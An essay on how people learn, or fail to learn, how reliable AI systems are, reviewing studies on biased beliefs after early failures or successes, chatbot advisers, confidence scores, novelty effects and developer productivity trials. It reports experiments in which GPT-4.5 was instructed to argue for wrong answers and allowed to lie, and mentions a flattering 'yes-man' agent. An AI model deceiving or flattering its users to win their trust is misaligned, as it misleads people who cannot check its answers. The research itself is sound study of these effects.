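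0.91 × 70% + 0.09 × 0% = 63.7%.

The average estimate is too low even though nobody has miscounted or overreacted to a failure, because further use corrects the estimates that were too high but never the lowest ones.

Concluding that a model is useless after two failures is extreme, but more cautious users show the same bias. Someone who starts out treating every success rate as equally likely would estimate 25% after two failures. If that estimate is low enough to make such users quit, the average belief settles at about 66%. Quitting may also be sensible, since a person with ten tasks and a decent alternative has little reason to try a third task on a tool that has failed twice. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, explains why even a rational learning procedure can produce this bias.

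Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if people use an option less after a bad experience instead of quitting it altogether. He also showed that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will underestimate an option in this way.

An upgrade makes the average underestimate larger. If the developer raises the model's success rate from 70% to 90%, the remaining users eventually notice and raise their estimates to 90%. The 9% who quit still believe the rate is 0%, so the average belief is 81.9%, and the shortfall has grown from 6.3 points to 8.1. Only 1% of the people who first try the model after the upgrade see two failures in a row, so early adopters are more likely than newcomers to think the model useless. An evaluator can make the same mistake by trying a dangerous task twice, recording that the model can't do it and not retesting after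 the next update.

The hot stove effect cannot explain the choices in Dietvorst's experiments, because everyone in a given condition saw the same number of forecasts before choosing. It also cannot explain why the entomologists in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues kept their distrust while the classifier improved, because they continued to see its answers. But the effect can preserve distrust that begins for another reason, such as an overreaction to a single error.

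The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* notes that friends and bosses can break the pattern by getting people to do things they would otherwise avoid, which gives them new evidence. News of an improvement might also bring former users back. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, which reports five experiments with 1,167 people, participants used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning. But a label is weaker evidence than a new trial, and it could attract people to a system that has not improved.

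Giving every system more chances has a drawback, as Denrell and March point out. It protects good models from bad luck, but it also keeps people using bad ones for longer. If users quit only when their first five tasks all fail, instead of their first two, a model with a 70% success rate loses 0.2% of them instead of 9%. But if the model is right only 20% of the time, 67% of users are still there after five tasks, compared with 36% under the two-failure rule.

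### The mirror case: stopping checks after early successes

A reviewer can make the opposite error by ceasing to check a model that has done well at first. If the model is right 90% of the time, the chance that its first five answers are all correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Suppose that reviewers who see such a run conclude that the model is always right and stop checking, while the others continue until they know the true rate. The average belief is then

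0.59 × 100% + 0.41 × 90% = 95.9%.

More than half of the reviewers now approve every mistake and have no reason to revise their estimates. Approving an answer without checking it produces no evidence, so high estimates survive here, whereas low ones survived in the first example because the evidence came from using the model. Some errors will still become obvious without checking, such as one that crashes a program, but subtle ones may not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who never learned the correct answers were as easily persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right.

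Five correct answers are weak evidence, because a model that is right only 55% of the time would get five in a row about once in 20 attempts. A more careful reviewer, who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, would estimate 86% after five successes, slightly below the true 90%. But if this reviewer also stops checking, the estimate will stay at 86% even if an update or harder tasks lower the model's success rate to 60%.

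## Chatbot advisers: what people learn with and without feedback

People can use a chatbot for a long time without finding out how often it is right. They mostly ask about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot a wrong answer, and often nobody corrects it later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn about a chatbot in this situation, and what changes when they get ground-truth feedback, meaning they are told the correct answer after each judgment.

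Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). The researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong, and average accuracy in the first experiment was 49%, no better than guessing.

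Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

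### The adviser's record with and without feedback

In experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In experiment 2, another 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the answers. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the researchers then ran experiment 3, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question was:

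| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments 1 and 2: always right | 95% | 90% |
| Experiments 1 and 2: right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Experiments 1 and 2: never right | 61% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: always right | 67% | 38% |
| Experiment 3: never right | 21% | 48% |

In experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. Someone that unsure might change their answer for no particular reason. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence, or about 40%. Participants still followed the adviser that had been wrong four times clearly more often than that. Students who had just learned that all four of its answers were wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them followed it anyway.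 Lee and See drew this distinction between trust and reliance.

The rates in experiment 2 are all close to 90%, which leaves little room for an adviser's record to make a difference. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by making persuasion harder. Its fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser had to talk them out of that answer. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of people, and the one that had never been right persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

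The last two figures come from only 97 people in total, and the 10-point difference between them is about one standard error, so they don't show that people prefer a bad adviser. With so few people, there could still be a moderate effect in either direction, but probably not one as large as the 46-point difference between the two advisers when people got feedback.

Feedback also left some people worse off. The adviser with the perfect record talked two thirds of the students who got feedback out of a correct answer, and far fewer of those who didn't. The students had decent grounds for switching. Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions so that each participant got two right and two wrong. Feedback therefore showed students that half of these confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had made no mistakes. People who rely heavily on a good adviser will also accept its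 rare errors unless they can check the answer itself.

About half of the students in experiment 3 had no conversation and only saw a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. With feedback, 25% followed the last of these hints if the earlier ones had all been right, and 6% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The conversations were much more persuasive overall, but people could apparently learn from the adviser's record without rapport, as long as they were told whether it had been right.

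### High reliance from the first conversation

In experiment 1, the always-right adviser persuaded 80% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it proved itself. They examined this more closely in experiment 4, with adults recruited online whose average age was 37. All of them got feedback. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and it was right on either all or half of the first four questions.

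On the first question, 83% of people switched to GPT-5's answer when it disagreed with theirs, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Across all five questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time.

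People probably gain some trust in a language model from a good record, but their trust starts so high that it has more room to fall than to rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust is "lost rather than gained", which may be slightly too strong. Their comparison could have hidden a gain, because about 80% of the first-question arguments were for true answers, which were easier to argue for, against half of those on the last question. In a fairer comparison, the share of people GPT-5 persuaded rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record, an increase that was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and marginal in another. In experiment 3, people also followed the always-right adviser much more often when feedback confirmed its record.

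The gap between GPT-5 and the human advisers doesn't show a preference for machines either, because GPT-5 may simply have made a better case. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer they were given, often on subjects they knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had. Most of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly, while those who talked to a person were split about evenly. Human advisers also gained little from a perfect record. They persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could easily be chance.

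All the participants who received no feedback were psychology students at one American university. They had five short conversations in one sitting with no money at stake, so the experiments can't show what people would notice after fifty conversations, or if their mistakes had consequences. Two-choice questions also hide incompetence, because the wrong option usually looks plausible. In an open-ended answer, an adviser could make an obvious error, such as dating the American constitution to 1450.

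Even students who received feedback were unsure why the never-right adviser in experiment 1 had said so many false things. They thought honest error and deliberate instruction were about equally likely, but the model had been instructed to mislead them. Someone watching for a model that works against its users would need more than a correct estimate of its error rate.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

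Without feedback, people can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose that a person gets a share a of two-choice questions right, an adviser gets a share b right, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b.

How much a person can learn about an adviser from agreement depends on how accurate the person is. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, a difference that is fairly easy to notice. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the rates are 56% and 52%. Someone who is right half the time will agree with any adviser on half the questions, and so learns nothing from agreement.

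The students in the no-feedback groups were in exactly that position. Each had got two of the first four questions right, and the adviser agreed with each of them twice, whether it was always right or always wrong. They had little to go on apart from the quality of its arguments. This makes the experiments a clean test of feedback, but a harsh test of what people can learn without it, because people are often right about the things they feel sure of. (Not always, though. Across these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.)

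People do learn from agreement when it is informative. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard from simulated human advisers who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Even the half who got no feedback learned to tell the better advisers from the worse. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people weight agreement by their own confidence, so a disagreement counts most against an adviser when the person feels certain.

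Judging an adviser by agreement fails when the adviser shares the person's mistakes, because a bad adviser then looks good. Pescetelli and Yeung found the expected distortions when they made the advisers' answers depend on the participants'. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), the adviser was a machine learning model. People predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again, and the model made the same prediction as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of 20 cases about which people usually felt confident. Its rate of agreement affected how much they relied on it in the next ten cases. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases how accurate the model had been overall, and from then on reliance depended mostly on that figure. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would gain their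 trust in the same way, whatever its accuracy.

The students in the no-feedback groups resisted many false claims. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But on the fifth question, students who had heard four falsehoods relied on the adviser as much as students who had heard none. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

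### Learning what a confidence score means

Immediate feedback can teach people more about an AI than whether it is good or bad overall. Many systems report a confidence level for an answer, and it is often too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour was more common, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment.

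The animation was no help, because the colours were always equally common. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who always accepted or always rejected its answer would also be right half the time. Only the confidence score carried information. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of it, and in every version a person who knew exactly how to read the score could have judged the AI correctly on 97% of trials. Average accuracy was:

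| Confidence signal | When the AI was usually right | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, which took about nine minutes, people read the overconfident and underconfident signals just as well as they read the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the early trials, but only 19% in later ones.

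The reversed signal was much harder to learn. People began below chance because they assumed that higher confidence meant a better answer. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the group with the reversed signal, 44% fell short, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The exact figure depends on that threshold. Someone who guessed on every trial would pass it about 13% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would miss it about 23% of the time. But the difference between the groups is too large for luck alone to explain.

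An adviser that is always wrong on two-choice questions is also a reversed signal, since anyone who knows its record can get every answer right by choosing the opposite. The students in experiment 1 had four examples to learn this from, but most still followed the adviser on the fifth question.

### One step of learning

Li and Steyvers explain their results with a model of how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into an estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

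logit(v) = b + w × logit(c), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The number b is the person's baseline trust, which sets the estimate when the AI reports 50% confidence. The number w is the person's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, the person's estimate equals the AI's reported confidence. If w = 0, the person ignores the reported confidence, and if w is negative, their estimate falls as the reported confidence rises.

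Feedback changes both numbers. Write g for the outcome, 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, the difference between what happened and what the person expected, and α is a learning rate that sets how much they adjust:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × logit(c).

On average, people began with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.69. They therefore expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. Suppose it now reports 80%. Since logit(0.8) is 1.386,

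logit(v) = 0.6 + 0.69 × 1.386 = 1.56,

which makes v 83%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, b falls to 0.45 and w to 0.48. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence,

logit(v) = 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.386 = 1.12,

and v is 75%.

If the AI had been right, the estimate would have risen only from 83% to 84%. The error lowers it by 7 points. The learning rate is the same in both cases, but the error has a larger effect because the person already expected success. Someone who loses more trust after an error than they gain after a success is therefore not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

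The same error also changes how the person judges answers given with other levels of confidence. The estimate falls from 65% to 61% at a stated confidence of 50%, but rises from 41% to 45% at 20%, because the person now thinks the AI's confidence, high or low, is a weaker sign of whether its answer is right.

The single learning rate of 0.18 is a simplification. It is roughly where Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions before fitting the model, and the fitted rates differed between b and w and between right and wrong answers. People with the overconfident AI changed b quickly after an error (0.46) and w hardly at all (0.05). With those rates, the error in the example again lowers the estimate at 80% confidence to 75%, but the estimate at 20% confidence now falls from 41% to 34%. The person with the single rate has concluded that the confidence score means little, and the person with the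 fitted rates that the AI is generally worse than it claims. A researcher who asked both of them only about answers given with 80% confidence would miss this difference.

The people who failed to learn the reversed signal also began with a positive w, but theirs fell to about zero on average, while the learners' fell to −2.15. So the non-learners typically stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but didn't learn that it was a bad one. In the fitted model, the learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast as the non-learners after the AI's errors. This describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it, because the researchers estimated the rates from the same choices they used to sort people into the groups. Overall, the model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgments.

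Both updates need a value for g. Without feedback, a person has no prediction error to learn from unless they use their own opinion in place of the outcome. That can work if they know the subject. But if a persuasive adviser has just convinced them of a wrong answer, they will count it as a success, and in the example their estimate will rise to 84% instead of falling to 75%. This may partly explain why four wrong answers did the adviser no harm in the no-feedback groups, although none of the experiments tested it.

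### How far feedback corrects a judgment

Both papers support the claim that exposure improves people's judgment of an AI when they find out promptly whether it was right. Only the student experiments support the claim that exposure may do little without such feedback, because everyone in Li and Steyvers's experiment got immediate feedback. Their task was also unusually easy to learn from, since few real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly, and people outside the laboratory rarely learn the outcome within seconds.

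Other experiments also suggest that outcomes matter. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, feedback on outcomes raised people's reliance on an AI's predictions more, and more consistently, than explanations of how the AI worked did. But in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people who had received feedback on a series of problem sets still rated AI partners about 0.6 points more accurate than equally good human partners. Feedback also did little to correct people's view of themselves. They predicted similar scores for themselves and for weak partners who scored about 3 points lower than the average participant.

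Some people seem not to respond to feedback at all. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants updated on average about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Using the same data, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *The Belief Update Gate* that 67% of the estimates did not change at all from one answer to the next. Those that did change moved about as far as the rule prescribes, though this is partly a selection effect, since only estimates that moved were counted.

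Participants who never changed an estimate in 30 trials were off by 29.5 points on average at the end of a task, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, although the two groups had started about equally far off. A group's learning curve can therefore be smooth even if some of its members learned nothing. Still, leaving an estimate alone is often reasonable. If someone's estimate is 90% and has the weight of ten observations, a correct answer should raise it by less than one point, and few people would bother to move a slider by so little.

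Feedback may also arrive too late for people to know what it refers to. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack and another how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with a running score throughout and a final score at the end. After a bad game they often changed decisions that had little to do with the result, and they tended to blame one of the advisers. Even with the running score, they had trouble working out which decision or adviser was responsible. The study is small, and no group got feedback on individual decisions, so it can't show how much of the confusion came from the delay.

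## Weeks and months of use: fading novelty and growing skill

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. People may like a new tool more in the first hour than they will later, because they are curious about it, try harder with it and forgive more of its mistakes. This is the novelty effect, a temporary change in ratings or use caused by a system being new to the person. Ratings should fall as the effect fades, but people also learn to get better work out of a tool over the same weeks, which should raise ratings.

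### Three weeks with a writing tool

Long and colleagues, in *Not Just Novelty* (2024), looked for a novelty effect in a tool built on GPT-4. The tool helped scientists write the opening post of a Twitter thread explaining a technical topic to the public. It led them through seven steps, from everyday examples of the topic to a finished draft, and let them edit the prompt behind each step. In an earlier one-hour study, ten people had found the writing less demanding with such a tool than without it. To see whether the benefit would last, Long and colleagues asked 13 computer science researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, to use the tool in ten sessions of about 20 minutes over three weeks. Twelve finished, and one left after the first day for personal reasons.

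Eleven of the 12 said they came to understand the tool fully, after 4.3 sessions on average. Participants rated its usefulness at 5.47 out of 7 before that point and 6.32 afterwards. Long and colleagues call this a 12.1% improvement, because 0.85 points is 12.1% of seven. They conclude from the rise in ratings that there was no novelty effect.

However, the ratings may have dipped before they rose. They averaged 5.82 after the first session. Ten of the 55 ratings in the "before" group came from first sessions, so the other 45 must have averaged about 5.4. A drop from 5.8 to 5.4, then a rise to 6.3, is what one would expect if novelty faded before skill had grown.

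But nine of those 45 ratings came from the only participant who never felt he had mastered the tool. He worked on theoretical computer science, which offers few everyday examples, and Long and colleagues counted all ten of his sessions as "before". If he rated the tool at about 3.7 in those nine sessions, everyone else's early ratings could have stayed near 5.8. In that case, there would have been no dip, and the others' later gain would have been about 0.5 points instead of 0.85.

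Most of the gain seems to have come from skill at prompting. Ratings of the seven steps stayed about the same, while the rating for prompt editing rose from 5.07 to 5.87. Participants edited 89 of the 720 prompts they could have changed. Some repeated the topic when the drafts strayed from it, and others asked for 10 or 20 suggestions instead of five. No group worked without prompt editing, so the link between prompting skill and the gain is inferred from ratings that rose together. Participants, who were the only people to check their posts, considered 68% of the early ones and 86% of the later ones accurate and unbiased.

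With only 12 participants, the study can show that first ratings aren't always the highest, but not how often ratings rise. One of the 12 never got comfortable with the tool, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 38%. Participants also decided in hindsight when they had come to understand the tool, and some may have picked the session in which it began to work well for them, which would produce a rise by itself. The three weeks included little more than three hours of use, which someone who uses a chatbot every day might reach in a week. Novelty may take longer to wear off.

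### Longer studies point in different directions

Later studies lasted longer. In the classroom study by Nixon and colleagues, students chatted with their team's AI agent for about ten minutes a week and rated how helpful it had been. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times in six months. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien surveyed US adults every two months from September 2024 to July 2025 for its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) compared 114 people's answers with their own earlier answers over more than a year.

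| Study | Length | Participants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tool | 3 weeks | 13 started, 12 finished | Rated usefulness rose |
| AI teammate | 5 weeks | 48 students in 17 teams | Rated helpfulness followed the agent's behaviour |
| University surveys | 6 months | 21, then 36, then 23 | Rated reliability and daily use rose |
| US panel | 10 months | 1,007 in the first wave, 434 in the last | Willingness to delegate fell |
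| AI dependence | Over a year | 114 people compared with themselves | Self-rated dependence rose, positive and negative attitudes weakened |

The US panel result comes second-hand from WRKdefined, a podcast network, which summarised a six-wave, ten-month study of more than 1,000 Americans. That design matches the institute's panel, so the two are very probably the same study. The summary gives the direction of the change but not its size.

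The directions differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. In the panel, researchers asked people how much AI help they wanted with various writing tasks. Their willingness to delegate fell mostly for personal tasks and held fairly steady for professional writing. If people had come to think that AI writes badly, they should have wanted less help at work too. More likely, they had decided that they would rather write some things themselves, as someone might with a wedding speech even if they believed a chatbot would write a good one.

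People can also use AI often without wanting it in charge. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from before and after generative AI became popular. In the later survey, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with a human stepping in only when necessary. The only exception was hiring, where support rose from 18% to 20%. These answers don't measure how often people think AI is right.

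People may also act differently from how they say they would. WRKdefined's summary reports that people became less willing to disclose information to AI systems. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, found that over time they disclosed personal data more often and used ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes, including health. These users were not the people in the panel, and anyone with a long chat history to donate had kept using ChatGPT. Still, a survey that finds growing reluctance is weak evidence that people are using AI less.

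*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* found that people rated themselves as more dependent on AI at the end than at the start, by about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. This is roughly what we would expect from fading novelty if a new technology first excites and alarms people and later becomes ordinary. A drop in enthusiasm therefore need not mean a lower opinion of what the technology can do.

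### Changes in the sample and in the tool

The university surveys come closest to measuring judgments of performance. On an eight-point scale, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 in the first wave to 5.0 in the second and was 4.9 in the third. Daily use rose from 52% to 96%. Ratings of how safely AI handles data fell from 5.9 to 4.9, so people didn't simply become more favourable to AI in general.

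But participants left and joined between the waves, and the share of students rose from 43% in the first sample to 61% in the last. This change in who answered could easily have produced part of the increase in rated reliability or of the drop in rated data safety. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the first and last samples are treated as separate groups, the increase in reliability is about twice its standard error, and the drop in data safety is about 1.7 times its standard error.

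The surveys also included four mathematics problems, which give some idea of how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Participants got 95% of the answers right on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed they had the correct solution was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who did. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, so the two figures may cover partly different people. Even so, after months of nearly universal use, this group had evidently not learned when to doubt an answer.

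Dropout is a bigger problem for the US panel, which lost 57% of its participants. The invitation in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* went to people who had answered all five earlier surveys and promised $10 for completing the set. People who stay that long may differ from those who leave. Henestrosa (2025) adds in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* that the panel consists mainly of AI users and doesn't represent the population. Henestrosa also notes that participants may have tired of the questions, especially in the first and last waves, which were the longest. If enthusiasts were more likely to stay, willingness to delegate fell further than the averages suggest, but the direction of the error is hard to guess if people who needed the money were more likely to stay.

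Nixon and colleagues had less trouble with dropout because their participants were taking a course together. Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Earlier impressions showed no sign of affecting later ratings once the analysis accounted for the agent's current behaviour. The entomologists, by contrast, never regained their trust in a classifier after its early mistakes. But the students were judging whether a teammate had contributed that week, which they could see for themselves.

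Yet teams with the encouraging agent ended up rating their own collaboration higher than other teams did. The teams that found their agent least helpful improved the most (a correlation of 0.64). Nixon and colleagues suggest that the agent may have gradually helped quiet members to speak, or that teams may have bonded over how useless it was. With 17 teams, they can't tell which. A researcher who asked only whether the collaboration was going well could mistake such bonding for growing appreciation of the AI.

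### What experienced users do differently

The participants in the writing study thought they had become better at prompting. In Anthropic's much larger comparison of Claude users, described earlier, those who had signed up at least six months before were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation.

Part of that difference could arise because experienced users bring Claude different work. Suppose that everyone succeeds in 80% of coding conversations and 60% of tutoring conversations. If experienced users' conversations are 60% coding and 40% tutoring, they succeed 72% of the time. If newcomers' conversations are 40% coding and 60% tutoring, they succeed 68% of the time. Experienced users then have a success rate 4 points higher, even though they are no better at using Claude.

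Anthropic therefore compared experienced users with newer ones within narrow categories, then combined the differences. The categories came from O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and from clusters of similar requests, such as financial analysis of particular companies. The combined difference would be zero in the coding and tutoring example, but it was about 3 points in the real data, so the choice of tasks accounts for roughly 2 of the original 5. The further controls, for choice of model, country and type of use (work, study or personal), brought the difference back up to about 4 points.

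The controls may remove some real skill. Knowing what to ask is part of using a model well, and a person who has learned that Claude is bad at a certain kind of request may stop making it. Vafa and colleagues similarly showed that a model's success in use depends on which questions people bring to it. Choosing the right model for a task is also a skill. On the other hand, the controls don't remove all the differences between users within a category. Two people who ask for the same financial analysis may know very different amounts about finance, and the one who knows more can write a better request on the first day.

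Experienced users also go back and forth with Claude more often to improve a result, and less often hand over a whole task with one instruction. Anthropic had earlier guessed that the most sophisticated users would automate more. This habit of revising resembles what participants in the writing study learned to do, but it could equally be how technically minded people have always worked. Users who had signed up a year before also devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

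Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and its error rates may differ between the two groups. Suppose 70% of conversations in each group truly succeed. If Claude wrongly passes 10% of the newcomers' failures and 20% of the experienced users' failures, the measured success rates are 73% and 76%, a 3-point difference even though the true rates are equal. Such a bias is plausible because a conversation with several rounds of revision may end with a polished answer and a satisfied user even when the answer is wrong. People could estimate the size of the bias by checking a sample of conversations from each group without knowing which group they came from.

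Survivorship could also produce the difference, if most people who got poor results had left within six months. Comparing people within the same task doesn't rule this out, because less successful users may leave whatever the task. In addition, the sample consists of conversations, so heavy users of Claude count for more than people who have almost stopped using it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who use the companion chatbot service Character.AI, lost most of its participants between rounds. It questioned 1,182 active users and tried to reach them again about a year later, but only 439 responded. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept these 108 in the main analysis and recorded their use as zero. They also applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to respond and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction can't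 show what the other 743 people did, however. The share of the original users who had quit chatbots could be anywhere from 9%, if all the missing people still used them, to 72%, if none did.

Anthropic could separate learning from survivorship by following the same accounts over time, ideally on similar tasks and with an unchanged model.

### Two errors in one rating

If people do learn to prompt better, a newcomer's rating of a model can contain two opposite errors. Write C(t) for the model's success rate under good elicitation, E(t) for the part of it that a person fails to get because of poor prompting, and N(t) for what novelty adds to their estimate. Leaving other influences aside, their estimate is

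J(t) = C(t) − E(t) + N(t),

and the gap between their estimate and the model's best performance is

G(t) = N(t) − E(t).

The following figures are invented, but they show how the two errors can hide each other:

| | Success rate under good elicitation | Lost to poor prompting | Added by novelty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 85% | 25 points | 15 points | 75% |
| Six months later | 85% | 10 points | 0 points | 75% |

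The estimate is 75% both times, so a survey would show neither a novelty effect nor any learning. But in the first week this person gets good results 60% of the time, so they overestimate their own success by 15 points. Six months later they get good results 75% of the time, and the estimate is correct. Both times, they underestimate what a skilled user can get from the model by 10 points.

Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on how much novelty added at first. If novelty had added only 5 points, the estimate would have risen from 65%. If it had added 30, the estimate would have fallen from 90%. Skill grows by the same amount in all these cases. The higher ratings in the study by Long and colleagues therefore don't rule out a novelty effect, since something else, probably growing skill, could have outweighed it.

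The first-week estimate of 75% is too low for an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, even though novelty has raised it, and too high for someone planning how ordinary staff will use the model. Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may mix the same two errors.

To separate the two errors, one could measure the person's own success rate on a set of marked tasks and a skilled user's success rate with the same model on the same tasks. In the first week of the example, these are 60% and 85%. The person's estimate of 75% is 15 points above their own rate, which is the amount that novelty added. Their own rate is 25 points below the skilled user's, which is the amount lost to poor prompting. Asking the same person for another estimate six months later would not separate the errors, because both will have changed by then, and the model may have changed too.

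## Developers and laboratory staff: self-reports as evidence of capability

People who use AI at work every day can be wrong about whether it saves them time. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. But according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

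So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it and felt like 80. The developers couldn't easily notice the slowdown because they did each task only once and had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Like the students who never learned whether their chatbot adviser was right, they gained experience with AI without getting feedback on their judgments.

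The slowdown was much the same across the first 50 hours that developers spent with Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. Learning to use the tool well may take longer than 50 hours, but one person's results are not enough to establish that.

The trial is a good reason to doubt sincere reports of how much AI helps, and AI companies have used such reports to estimate what their models can do. It doesn't show that the models of early 2025 were bad at programming, because it measured speed, and a capable model can still slow down an expert who has to prompt it, wait for it and check its work.

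### A second trial and the tasks left out of it

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
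| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. The larger problem, in METR's view, was that the developers' opinions of AI affected which people and tasks it could measure. More developers turned the trial down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from joining. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

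Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so the average saving is 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the average saving in the trial is 10%.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. This assumes that the developers were roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most. They may have been, since someone can misjudge the average benefit and still rank the tasks correctly. But the first trial is a reason for caution, and the second can't test the assumption because the developers held back the tasks needed to test it.

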